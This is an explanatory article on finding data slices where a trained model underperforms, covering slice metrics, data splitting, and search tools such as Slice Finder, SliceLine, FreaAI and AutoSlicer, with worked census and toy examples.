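# Finding data slices where a trained model underperforms, and checking that they hold on new data

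## What a data slice is and why average accuracy hides weak ones

Developers usually summarize a model's performance with a single number, such as accuracy, which is the share of examples in a dataset that the model gets right. Mistakes are seldom spread evenly across the dataset, so this average can hide groups on which the model does badly. For example, a model that estimates income from census records may do well on most people but badly on self-employed people over 60. Researchers call an easily described group like this a slice. Once developers find a weak slice, they can collect more training data of that kind or send those cases to a human reviewer. Software can search for weak slices, but the ones it returns often look worse on the data where it found them than on new data.

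### Measuring a slice

A slice is the subset of the data that meets some condition, called the slice rule, such as "age over 60 and self-employed". The rule matters more than the list of rows it selects, since anyone can apply it to next month's records. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) describes an IBM tool that finds such rules, and gives examples from a census income model with an overall accuracy of about 85%. The model's accuracy is about 80% for people aged 33 to 64, and 67% for people who work 40 to 43 hours a week and belong to one coded category of employer.

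Support, error rate, lift and error coverage describe the size of a slice and how badly the model does on it. *Automatic Generation of Attention Rules For Containment of Machine Learning Model Errors* (Ackerman, Bendavid and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy dataset of 1,000 rows on which a model makes 50 errors. A rule selects a slice of 37 rows that contains 13 of the errors. The slice's support is the number of rows in it, 37. Its error rate is the share of those rows that the model gets wrong, 13 out of 37, or 35%. The other 963 rows contain the remaining 37 errors (the repeated number is a coincidence), an error rate of just under 4%. Lift is the error rate inside the slice minus the error rate outside it, here about 31 percentage points. Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the slice, 13 out of 50, or 26%. That is about seven times the 3.7% that 37 random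 rows would cover on average.

A high error rate doesn't imply high error coverage, or vice versa. In the toy dataset, a slice made of one misclassified row has an error rate of 100% but an error coverage of 2%. The whole dataset, taken as one slice, has an error coverage of 100%, but its error rate is the average.

Large lifts occur with current models. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in documents made of linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. Half the questions needed a chain of three lookups to get from a project to its code, and the other half needed one lookup. The error rate was 65% on the three-lookup chains and 7.5% on the single lookups, a lift of 57.5 points. The overall accuracy of 64% is far from the accuracy on either half.

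### The census example

The best-known example comes from *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018), which describes a tool named Slice Finder. The researchers trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on census records of about 30,000 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

They scored it by log loss instead of error rate. The model estimates each person's probability of earning more than $50,000. Log loss is the average of −ln *p* over all the people, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true answer. A perfect model scores 0, and one that answers 50% every time scores 0.693. This model scored 0.35 overall, the same as a model that always gives the true answer a probability of about 70%.

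| Slice | Support | Log loss | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | 0.004 |
| Men | 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.005 |
| Women | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.007 |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.009 |
| Professional occupations | 4,000 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.016 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.033 |

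The overall figure is the average of the slice figures, weighted by support. If the model's loss is 0.41 on twenty thousand men and 0.22 on ten thousand women, its overall loss is 0.35, which matches neither group's loss. The average almost completely hides a weak slice when the slice is small. People with doctorates make up 1.3% of the data. If the model's loss on them doubled to 1.12, far worse than predicting a 50% probability every time, the overall loss would rise by less than 0.01, and few developers would notice.

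The table also shows why lift compares a slice with the rest of the data rather than with the average. Men have a loss of 0.41 and women 0.22, a gap of 0.19. People in professional occupations have a slightly higher loss than men, at 0.45, but everyone else has a loss of about 0.33, so the gap is only about 0.12. Comparing men with the average would understate their gap because they make up two thirds of the data.

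The 0.56 for doctorates was computed on a sample and would come out a little differently on another. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) shows that when an estimate uses only a group's own labels, its variance is proportional to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled examples. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is proportional to 1/√*n*. Chung and colleagues list an effect size for each slice (the gap in loss divided by the typical spread of individual losses), and those effect sizes imply a spread of about 0.65. Dividing 0.65 by the square root of 400 gives a standard error of 0.033 for doctorates. There are fifty times as many men, so their figure is about seven times as precise.

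The range two standard errors either side of the doctorates' loss is 0.50 to 0.62. This estimate is the least certain in the table, but even the low end is well above 0.35, so the weakness looks real, provided nobody singled out doctorates because their figure was high. Log loss also penalises correct predictions made with low confidence, so a model can have a high log loss on a group and still get most of its members right.

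### Three sets of data

Checking a model for weak slices takes three separate sets of labelled data, meaning data for which someone has recorded the right answers. The developers fit the model on the training set. They search for slices on the build set, which the model has not seen. Then they check what they found on the evaluation set, which had no part in either the training or the search. In their 2023 experiments Ackerman and colleagues gave 70% of each dataset to training and 15% to each of the other two, and repeated the random division ten times. (Terms vary. Many papers say "validation" or "discovery" set for the build set, and "test" or "holdout" set for the evaluation set.)

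The training set is usually the largest of the three, but searching it reveals few weak slices because a flexible model fits its training data almost perfectly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point for deep learning models. The few remaining training errors carry little information about how the model will do on other data. In the *FreaAI* experiments, a random forest that attributes pages of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, to its copyists was about 99.9% accurate on the training data and 97.9% accurate on unseen data. That is roughly one error per thousand pages in training and twenty-one on unseen data. Someone who searched only the training data would miss nearly all of the model's weaknesses, because the model has in effect memorised that data. Ackerman and colleagues do suggest one use for training errors, which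 is that a small slice that is weak even on the training data may need more training examples of its kind.

Once a search has used the errors in the build set to choose a slice, those errors no longer give an independent measure of how weak the slice is. The evaluation set provides that measure. Both the slice's error rate and its share of the data can differ there. A rule that selected 5% of the build set may select 8% of the evaluation set, or no rows at all.

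Splitting the data leaves fewer errors in each part, and the search relies on those errors to find weak slices. The Avila dataset has 21,867 records, and the model in the 2023 experiments got 3% of them wrong, so a 15% build set held around 100 errors, spread over twelve copyists. Ackerman and colleagues thought this was too few for the slices found there to carry over well to new data.

### Large enough to trust, small enough to inspect

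The two *FreaAI* rules quoted earlier show how hard it is to choose a useful slice size. The slice aged 33 to 64 contains 8,538 of the 14,653 people in the test data, or 58%. Its error rate is about 20%, against 7% for everyone else, and it contains about 80% of the model's errors. But a reviewer cannot read through 8,538 cases, and knowing that the slice is roughly working-age adults does little to narrow down the cause of the errors.

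The slice defined by working hours and employer has an error rate of 33% and contains 141 people, few enough for anyone to inspect. But it covers only about 2% of the errors, so fixing them all would lower the overall error rate from 14.8% to 14.5%. The 33% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, compared with less than 1 for the large slice.

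A slice needs enough examples for its error rate to be reliable and for fixing it to matter. Chung and colleagues warn that simply searching for the worst slices is misleading, because performance on small slices is noisy and some harmless ones will look bad. A common safeguard is to set a minimum slice size, which *AutoSlicer* (Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C., 2022) lets the user choose.

Taken together, though, the slices should not cover too much of the data. FreaAI can return several thousand slices for one model, and although each is narrow, together they often cover a large share of the dataset. Someone who sent every case in a weak slice to a human would then send most cases, and the model would save little work. The usual solution is a size budget, which caps the share of the build set that the chosen slices can cover together, for instance at 10%.

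### Named in advance or found by search

One of the two ways to arrive at a slice is to name it before seeing any results, because the law protects the group or because experience suggests trouble. The National Physical Laboratory did this when it tested the face recognition algorithm that British police use to search their national database. It designed the tests to look for effects on protected characteristics, in particular race, age and gender. The UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the tests reports that in some circumstances the algorithm was more likely to return wrong matches for some groups than for others. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives false positive rates from the test report of 0.04% for white subjects, 4% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for black subjects. The 5.5% is itself an average over black men, at 0.4%, and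 black women, at 9.9%.

As that last pair of numbers shows, naming slices by hand works only if somebody thinks of the right combination and the dataset records it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares slices defined by recorded attributes with slices found by an algorithm, using a model that detects an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The model's overall accuracy was 0.87, with 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women. Across 17 groups defined by recorded attributes, accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When an algorithm sorted the images into 15 groups by similarity, the range was 0.61 to 0.92. In the worst of these groups, the model labeled nearly every image as showing an enlarged heart.

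Some of that wider range comes from how common the condition was in each group, which varied from 8% to 61%. The sorting also used the model's own predictions, which made it easier to separate the images the model handles differently. Still, no column in the data marked the images on which the model always predicts yes, so finding them required some kind of search.

A search can find slices that no analyst would think to check. Slice Finder's top results on the census data include married people, which an analyst might have guessed, and the 67 people whose recorded capital gain was exactly $4,386. It finds slices like the second because it checks nearly every candidate. Liu and colleagues counted 63,861 candidate slices in census data, using rules of up to three conditions.

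The two routes differ statistically because of that number. When a person names one slice in advance, chance is as likely to make its error rate look too low as too high. A search that reports only the worst of 63,861 candidates favours those that chance has made look worse. An analyst can introduce the same bias without any software by looking at the results before deciding which groups to test. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a toolbox for testing medical imaging models, call this "hypothesizing after the results are known", a recognised form of malpractice in statistics.

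When a search reports a weak slice, some of the weakness may disappear on new data. In their audit, Repantis and colleagues deliberately built the difficulty of long lookup chains into the test, so that weakness was real. Its lift was 67 points on the 80 questions they used to select patterns, but 48 on the 80 they held back. Results from samples that small vary a good deal, and part of the drop may be chance. But of the six patterns they confirmed, the three with the largest lifts on the first set all had smaller lifts on the second, and the three with the smallest all had larger ones.

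## How slice finders search tabular data

Tabular data has a row for each example and a column for each feature, such as age or occupation. A slice rule for such data is usually a conjunction, a list of conditions that must all hold for a row. A slice finder takes the build set and the model's error on each row, and looks for conjunctions that pick out weak slices. Slice Finder, SliceLine and FreaAI, three tools from 2018 to 2021, introduced search methods that newer tools still build on.

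### Why the search is hard

Suppose a table has *m* features with *d* possible values each. For a rule with *k* conditions, there are C(*m*, *k*) ways to choose the features and *d*ᵏ ways to choose their values, so there are C(*m*, *k*) × *d*ᵏ such rules. The total over all lengths is (*d* + 1)ᵐ − 1. The census data has 14 features. If each had ten values, there would be 140 slices with one condition, 9,100 with two, 364,000 with three and about 380 trillion in all. The 63,861 candidates that Liu and colleagues counted have at most three conditions.

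In a dataset of 30,000 people, nearly all of those 380 trillion slices are empty, but the occupied ones overlap heavily. Each person has one value for each of the 14 features, and so belongs to 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 slices, one for every non-empty combination of features. A single misclassified person raises the error rate of all of them, so a search can easily return the same weakness many times under different rules.

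Adding a condition can only reduce a slice's support. The error rate can move either way, as Chen, Zhao and Xu note in *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a tool for debugging image models. Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 200 people, with 50 people in each combination of man or woman and under or over 40. If ten errors are on young men and ten are on older women, the error rate is 10% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, the same as the overall rate. Yet it is 20% for young men and older women, and zero for young women and older men. A search that stops splitting a slice because its error rate looks ordinary can therefore miss a weak slice inside it.

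Splitting a slice also tends to raise the worst error rate. The slice's error rate is the weighted average of its parts' error rates, so at least one part is as bad as the whole, and usually one is worse. If the splitting continues far enough, it produces single misclassified rows, each with an error rate of 100%. Every slice finder therefore has to balance error rate against support, and the tools differ most in how they do this.

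### Slice Finder

Chung and colleagues considered scoring slices by a weighted sum of size and loss, and decided against it because users would find the weights hard to set. In Slice Finder the user sets a minimum effect size instead:

effect size = √2 × (*L*ᵢₙ − *L*ₒᵤₜ) / √(*V*ᵢₙ + *V*ₒᵤₜ)

*L* is the average loss and *V* is the variance of the individual losses, each computed separately inside and outside the slice. An effect size of 1 means that the two averages differ by one standard deviation. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

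The loss can be log loss, or 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose a model makes 50 errors on a dataset of 1,000 rows. Slice A has 40 rows and 10 errors, an error rate of 25% against 4.2% for the other rows. Slice B has 200 rows and 20 errors, an error rate of 10% against 3.75% for the other rows. The effect sizes are 0.62 for A and 0.25 for B. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, only A qualifies, even though B contains twice as many errors.

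Support plays no part in the formula, but it does affect the ranking. Slice Finder puts qualifying slices with the fewest conditions first, then those with larger support, then those with a larger effect size, and returns the first *k*. It searches one level at a time:

1. Cut numeric features into ranges, and group the rare values of other features as "other values".
2. Compute the effect size of every slice with one condition.
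3. Put the slices that reach the threshold in order, test each for statistical significance, and report those that pass.
4. Stop once there are *k* slices. Otherwise, add one condition to each slice that failed either check, drop any new slice that lies inside a reported one, and check the rest in the same way.

This is a breadth-first search of a lattice, a network that links each slice to the slices that add one condition to it.

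On the census data, with a minimum effect size of 0.4, the top five slices were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406), and people with a recorded capital gain of exactly $3,103 (94) or $4,386 (67). The husbands and wives add up to 13,869, so the second and third slices mostly repeat the first. Slice Finder keeps them because it compares the slices' conditions, not their rows, and "husband" doesn't contain the condition "married". The $4,386 slice has the largest effect size of the five, 0.94 against 0.58 for married people, but ranks last because it is the smallest.

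Slice Finder's search stops early, so it seldom reaches combinations of conditions. On the census data, it looked at pairs of conditions only when the user asked for 70 or more slices. It also never searches within a slice it has already reported. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) argue in *SliceLine* that this can hide the slices with the largest errors. For example, the census model that Ackerman and colleagues tested had an error rate of 20% for people aged 33 to 64, which works out to an effect size of 0.39. The error rate was 25% among the 3,019 of them who worked more than 40 hours a week. With a threshold of 0.3 and suitable age ranges, Slice Finder would report the broad group and never examine the narrower one.

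Whether that is a fault depends on what the user wants. Chung and colleagues were aiming for a short list of simple, large slices, which is easy to read. A user looking for the worst failures would want the long-hours group.

#### The decision-tree variant

Slice Finder can also search with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two, using one condition for each split. The tool trains the tree to separate the examples that the model being tested misclassified from the rest. It then goes down the tree level by level and applies the same checks to the slices it finds.

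The slices in a decision tree never overlap, so when two weak slices share members, the tree cannot find both in full. On the census data, the tree split on marriage first and found the same 14,065 married people as the lattice search. All its other slices therefore contained only unmarried people. The next four had 7, 855, 5 and 101 people, and each took four or more conditions to describe. The seven-person slice, for example, was unmarried people with a capital gain between $7,298 and $8,614 and a low education score.

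On a balanced set of 984 credit card transactions, half of them fraudulent, the tree found only seven slices because its remaining parts were too small to split. But it is faster when the user wants fewer than five slices, since it checks far fewer candidates.

#### Recovering planted slices

Nobody knows the true weak slices of a real model, so Chung and colleagues created some artificially. They generated data with two features and two classes, and gave the model the rule that classifies it perfectly. They then picked random slices, some overlapping, and flipped each label in them with 50% probability. This made the model wrong on about half the examples in those slices and on none elsewhere.

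They scored each method by the examples in the slices it returned. Precision is the share of those examples that lie in planted slices, recall is the share of planted examples that the method returned, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. The lattice search consistently scored higher than the decision tree, which could not return overlapping slices. Clustering, which groups similar rows without looking at errors, scored much lower than either. The ranking was the same when they planted slices in the census data, but all the scores were lower, partly because the census model has weak slices of its own and finding one of those counted as a mistake.

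This test is easy because the errors are concentrated and every planted slice has the form that the lattice search looks for. A single planted slice with an error rate of 50%, against 0% in the rest of the data, has an effect size of 1.41, well above the threshold for "large". The experiment supports the point about overlap, but it provides little evidence about whether the search can find a slice with an error rate of 10% against 4%.

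Chung and colleagues also ran the search on random samples of the census data. A search of 1/128 of the data, about 234 people, scored 0.88 for agreement with the full search and took roughly a hundredth of the time. If that score is calculated by counting people, as it is for planted slices, most of it probably comes from finding the very large slice of married people again. A sample that small would contain an average of only 0.5 people with a capital gain of $4,386.

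### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm took the route that Chung and colleagues had rejected and combined error and size in one score. For a dataset of *n* rows and a weight *a* between 0 and 1,

score = *a* × (relative error − 1) − (1 − *a*) × (*n*/support − 1)

Relative error is the slice's error rate divided by the overall error rate. The first part of the score raises it for slices that are worse than average, and the second lowers it for small ones. The whole dataset scores 0 at any weight. SliceLine returns the *K* highest-scoring slices that score above 0 and contain at least 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

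Slices A and B from the earlier example change places depending on the weight:

| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 40 | 200 |
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Relative error | 5 | 2 |
| *n*/support | 25 | 5 |
| Score at *a* = 0.95 | 2.60 | 0.75 |
| Score at *a* = 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At 0.95, slice A scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 24 = 2.6. At 0.86, it scores only 0.86 × 4 − 0.14 × 24 = 0.08. B ranks above A once the value drops below about 0.87. A's score is negative below about 0.857. Below 0.8, both scores are negative, so SliceLine would return neither slice.

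#### Which weights work

At *a* = 0.5 no slice can score above zero. The score is then half of (relative error − *n*/support). Relative error is a slice's share of the errors divided by its share of the rows, which is the same as error coverage × *n*/support. Substituting gives

score = ½ × (*n*/support) × (error coverage − 1)

Error coverage can't exceed 1, so the score can't exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the slice contains every error in the dataset. A weight below 0.5 penalises small slices even more, so the score still can't exceed 0.

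The algorithm listing in *SliceLine* gives *a* = 0.5 among its inputs, and anyone who copied that value would get an empty list of slices. The paper's experiments on pruning and running time use 0.95. Sagadeeva and Boehm call 0.5 the balanced setting, and say that a slice with half the support and twice the relative error of another gets the same score. By the formula above, that is true only if the score is 0.

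The same substitution shows what a slice needs at any weight above 0.5. Its score is positive when

error coverage > (1 − *a*)/*a* + ((2*a* − 1)/*a*) × support/*n*

At *a* = 0.95 the right-hand side is 0.053 + 0.947 × support/*n*, so a slice with 1% of the rows must contain more than about 6.2% of the errors to score above zero. That requires an error rate of just over 6% in the slice if the model is wrong 1% of the time, but about 92% for the census model of Ackerman and colleagues, which is wrong 14.8% of the time. Their slice of 141 people with an error rate of 33% covers only 2% of the errors, so it could not score above zero at this weight. The slice aged 33 to 64, which contains more than half the people, scores 0.32. With an inaccurate model, a weight of 0.95 therefore still rules out most small slices, even though it seems to almost ignore size. This supports Chung and colleagues'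 concern that users would find such a weight hard to set.

#### Skipping slices without missing any of the best

SliceLine also searches the lattice level by level, but it doesn't stop at the first *K* slices that qualify. It avoids checking every candidate by calculating the highest score a slice could have. The idea comes from frequent itemset mining, which looks for products that shoppers often buy together. If few people buy a pair of products, few buy that pair plus a third, so the software can skip every larger set that contains the pair.

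A slice with several conditions is the overlap of its parents, the slices with one condition fewer. It can't have more rows than its smallest parent, or more errors than the parent with the fewest errors. Suppose that in the dataset of 1,000 rows, one parent has 100 rows and 8 errors and another has 60 rows and 5 errors. Their overlap has at most 60 rows and 5 errors. With a minimum support of 32 and *a* = 0.95, its highest possible score is 0.51, which it would get if it had 32 rows and all 5 errors, a relative error of 3.125. If SliceLine already has *K* slices that score 0.75 or more, it can discard the overlap without scanning the data.

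SliceLine discards a slice, along with every slice below it in the lattice, if it can't have enough rows to meet the minimum support, or if its highest possible score is at most 0 or at most the *K*-th best score so far. These limits also hold for the slices below, because adding conditions can't add rows or errors. The error rate alone would not allow this pruning, because it can rise as conditions are added. Since a slice's true score never exceeds the upper bound used for pruning, the search keeps the true top *K*, though it may return any of the slices that tie for last place.

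The software checks the remaining candidates with matrix multiplication. It turns each row into a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each feature value the row has. It turns each slice rule into a similar list, with a 1 for each feature value the rule requires. The row lists form one matrix and the rule lists form another, and multiplying the two counts how many of each rule's conditions each row meets. A row belongs to a slice with three conditions if the count is 3.

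#### How far it scales

The pruning is necessary even for tiny datasets. Sagadeeva and Boehm took a table of 397 salaries with five features and doubled its rows and columns. When the search neither pruned candidates nor removed duplicates, it ran out of memory after four levels.

On the census data, SliceLine took 5.6 seconds to search rules of up to three conditions. With no limit on the number of conditions, it finished after level 12 of 14, and no run on this dataset took more than 68 seconds. Slice Finder took more than 100 seconds, but it used a single worker, while SliceLine ran on a machine with 112 virtual cores. The two tools also search for different things, so these times are weak evidence of which algorithm is faster.

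SliceLine's largest test used one day of click records from the advertising company Criteo, with 192 million rows and 39 features that have 75.6 million distinct values between them. SliceLine searched slices defined by up to six conditions in 42 minutes on a cluster of 13 machines. Most of the time saved came from the minimum support of 1%, or 1.9 million rows. Only 209 values were that common, and SliceLine dropped the rest at the first level. It would therefore have missed a weakness that affected only a million clicks.

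The number of slices that met the minimum size was still growing at the sixth level, from 8,801 to 13,248. This happens because some features are strongly related, and adding a condition that nearly every row in a slice already meets hardly shrinks the slice. On two other datasets with this problem, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, so the guarantee covers only slices with up to that many conditions.

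### FreaAI

Slice Finder's lattice search and SliceLine both need numeric features to be divided into ranges before the search starts. SliceLine's experiments used ten ranges of equal width. A rule can select only one range per feature, so SliceLine could find "33 to 64" only if one of the ranges had those limits.

FreaAI sets each slice's limits during the search. Ackerman and colleagues train a separate decision tree on every set of one, two or three features. Each tree predicts whether the original model got a row right, so it has two classes however many the model has. They ignore how well the tree predicts and keep the branches where the model is wrong often enough. The conditions along each of these branches become a slice rule. With 14 features, they would train 14 + 91 + 364 = 469 trees, compared with hundreds of thousands of conjunctions.

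The main weakness of Slice Finder's single tree is that its slices can't overlap. Training many small trees also avoids this, because a tree on age and a tree on working hours can return slices that include some of the same people. No rule can involve more than three features, so the rules stay readable.

FreaAI has a second method for single numeric features. It finds the shortest interval that contains most of the rows, such as 90%, and shrinks it in steps of about 5%. If accuracy inside the interval falls, the smaller interval is a candidate slice. If accuracy rises, at least one of the two strips cut off must be weak, and FreaAI checks both. On a dataset of frog calls, shrinking the interval for one sound feature from 90% to 85% of the rows raised accuracy from 98.40% to 98.58%, which suggested that the model was weaker in the strips cut off.

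FreaAI then filters the candidates. By default, a slice's accuracy must be at least 4 points below the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's overall accuracy, and the slice must pass a significance test. It must also have at least 2 rows or a set percentage of the number of errors, whichever is larger. Ackerman and colleagues give the percentage as 0.5%, but their results fit 5%. The census model made about 2,170 errors, and 5% of that is about 108, the number of people in the smallest slice they report for it.

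The method gives no guarantee like SliceLine's, and Ackerman and colleagues say it may miss weak slices. A tree chooses its first split by considering one feature at a time. In the example of young men and older women, neither sex nor age alone separates right answers from wrong ones, so the tree has no good first split and may never reach the combinations of sex and age.

FreaAI also doesn't limit its output to a top *K*. For the census model, the trees on one and two features gave 321 candidate slices, and 306 passed the significance test. On a German credit dataset with 300 rows, where the model got about 71 rows wrong, they gave 639 candidates, and 185 passed. That is more than two reported slices for every error, so many of them must contain the same few errors.

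### AutoSlicer

Slice Finder and SliceLine work only with measures that are averages of per-row values, such as accuracy or log loss. This excludes some common measures, such as AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which depends on pairs of rows. *AutoSlicer*, by Liu and colleagues, describes a Google tool that can use almost any measure because it computes the measure separately for each slice. *SubROC* (2025) describes a search based on AUC.

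AutoSlicer spreads the work over many machines and has three ways of going through the candidates. The batch strategy checks them all. The iterative one goes level by level, like Slice Finder, and doesn't look inside slices that are already significant or too small. The priority strategy also skips those, but it expands the most suspicious of the remaining slices first and limits how many candidates it checks per round. It judges suspicion by the *p*-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if there were no real one. Liu and colleagues compared the three on rules of up to three conditions:

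| Dataset | Strategy | Candidates checked | Slices found | CPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Batch | 30,000 | 317 | 47 |
| Electricity | Iterative | 23,499 | 327 | 25 |
| Electricity | Priority | 15,114 | 302 | 15 |
| Census | Batch | 63,861 | 303 | 114 |
| Census | Iterative | 29,079 | 316 | 59 |
| Census | Priority | 30,308 | 374 | 14 |

On two larger datasets, of police traffic stops and of insured drivers, only the priority strategy finished within eight hours.

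On the census data, the priority strategy found 71 more slices than the batch strategy, even though the batch strategy had checked every candidate. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to chance. AutoSlicer estimates each result's uncertainty by recomputing it on random resamples of the data, and they used only 20. If that explanation is right, the list of weak slices can change noticeably between two runs on the same data.

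SliceLine took 5.6 seconds on 112 virtual cores, or at most about ten CPU minutes, which is far less than any figure in the table. But it does no resampling, so it doesn't estimate how uncertain its results are. It also skips slices smaller than 1% of the data, whereas Liu and colleagues set the minimum at a single row. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that a large minimum slice size, a short list of results and manual inspection already make false discoveries unlikely.

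### Tools and work since then

SliceLine has become the most reusable of these methods. DataDome (2022), a security company, released a Python version called Sliceline, and PyPI, the public index of Python packages, now lists release 0.3.1. In the documentation for an earlier version, the *Slicefinder* class defaults to a weight of 0.6, a minimum support of 10 rows, at most four conditions and a single slice as output. By the inequality above, a slice can score above zero at a weight of 0.6 only if it contains more than two thirds of all the errors. To find slices with a smaller share of the errors, users have to raise the weight.

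Recent work mostly applies the same kind of search to new kinds of tables. Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine on a language model's test results, using properties of the questions as features. In their test with linked tables, the error rate was 65% for all long lookup chains. It was 88% for the slice of long chains whose target did not come late, and 95% when the document was also not in a flat format. They treat such slices as candidates, not confirmed findings.

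In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used another model to label images with attributes such as "wearing a hat", then ran SliceLine on the table of labels. HiBug2 searches image labels with a similar method, skipping slices with fewer than ten images. Chen and colleagues report that this is 510 times faster than checking every combination.

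A developer about to replace a model may care more about where the new model is worse than the old one. Chung and colleagues suggested running Slice Finder on the difference between the two models' losses. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) presents DiffSub, a method designed for such comparisons. The paper uses it on the census data to compare logistic regression, a simple linear model, with gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Logistic regression did much worse than gradient boosting on people without a doctorate who had medium to high capital gains, with an error rate of 20%.

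Researchers also still disagree about weighted scores. In *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that any single score commits the user to one trade-off between size and deviation, often without the user knowing which. They prefer to have the user set a minimum support, and their method, AtomSD, then looks for the most unusual group of at least that size. AtomSD first divides the data into "atoms", regions within which the outcome follows the same distribution. They prove that, if the data really has this structure, some best group consists of whole atoms plus at most part of one more. A search can then choose among a limited number of atoms instead of all possible conjunctions. Finding the best choice can still take too long, so AtomSD adds and removes atoms one at a time until the result stops improving.

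Yang and colleagues compared AtomSD with four other methods on 19 datasets, using five minimum group sizes from 50 to 300 rows. AtomSD found the most unusual group in 78 of the 95 cases, measured on data held back from the search. Its margin is partly due to the setup, because they didn't retune the other methods for each minimum size and counted a result as zero if a method returned no group that was large enough.

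The AtomSD experiments used numeric outcomes, not model errors. A model's loss on each row is also numeric, so the method could in principle search for weak slices. But it measures how far a group's distribution differs from the overall one in any direction, so it would be just as likely to return a group on which the model does unusually well.

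## Choosing slices under a size budget

A slice finder usually returns more slices than a size budget allows, so the user has to decide which to keep. In *Machine Learning Model Drift Detection Via Weak Data Slices*, Ackerman, Dube and colleagues (2021) ran FreaAI on 50 random halves of the census test data, about 7,300 people each. It returned an average of 187 weak slices per half, which together contained 94% of the model's errors.

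### The attention rule

In their 2023 paper, Ackerman and colleagues treat this as a constrained choice. They look for an attention rule, a condition that decides whether a row needs extra attention. The rows it selects from a dataset are the attention set. For a size budget *b*, the task is to find the rule that

- maximises errors in the attention set ÷ errors in the build set,
- while keeping rows in the attention set ÷ rows in the build set at or below *b*.

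The first fraction is error coverage. Ackerman and colleagues suggest a budget of around 10%, and their experiments go up to 20%.

A rule built from slices selects every row that belongs to at least one of them. Each row counts once toward the budget, however many slices contain it. Two slices that each hold 6% of the data therefore fit a 10% budget if they overlap on at least 2% of the data.

### Greedy set cover

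With 187 slices there are 2¹⁸⁷ possible combinations, far too many to check. Ackerman and colleagues adapt a standard greedy method for set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with a few overlapping sets. The method adds one slice at a time and never removes one. At each step it picks the slice with the highest ratio of new errors to new non-errors, counting only rows that are not yet in the attention set.

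Suppose the build set has 1,000 rows and 50 errors, the budget is 10%, or 100 rows, and the search has found four slices:

| Slice | Rows | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Q | 45 | 13 | 29% |
| R | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| S | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |

P and Q share 30 rows, including 10 errors, and there is no other overlap.

1. The ratios are 12/28 = 0.43 for P, 13/32 = 0.41 for Q, 11/39 = 0.28 for R and 1/7 = 0.14 for S. The method adds P.
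2. Q would now add only 15 rows and 3 errors, so its ratio drops to 3/12 = 0.25. R's is still 0.28, so the method adds R. The attention set has 90 rows and 23 errors.
3. Q is next, but it would bring the set to 105 rows. The method stops.

Ranking slices by this ratio is the same as ranking them by the error rate among the rows they would add. A slice that adds only errors has an infinite ratio, so it always ranks first, even if it adds only one row.

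That preference can waste the budget. Suppose two slices don't overlap, and one has 2 rows, both errors, while the other has 100 rows, 40 of them errors. The method takes the small slice first, which leaves too little room for the large one, so it captures 2 errors when it could have captured 40.

In *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*≈0.42944*, Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) analyse greedy selection when every item has a fixed size. Choosing by gain per unit of size can be arbitrarily bad on its own, for the reason given in the example. They prove that the algorithm achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible value if it skips items that don't fit, continues through the rest, and then returns either its selection or the best single item, whichever has the higher value. If it stops at the first item that doesn't fit,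 the guarantee drops to 35.8%.

These guarantees don't carry over to slices, because the number of rows a slice adds depends on what is already in the set. A slice can even become a better choice after another is added, if the model is right on most of the rows they share. Both precautions take little extra work, though. In the four-slice example, skipping Q and adding S would give 98 rows and 24 errors.

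Ackerman and colleagues stop at the first slice that doesn't fit instead of skipping it. They order the slices once, for a budget of 20%, and for each smaller budget they keep as many slices from the start of that order as will fit. The advantage is that every attention set contains all the smaller ones. With skipping, a budget of 100 rows would select P, R and S, while a budget of 105 would select P, R and Q, so S would drop out as the budget grew.

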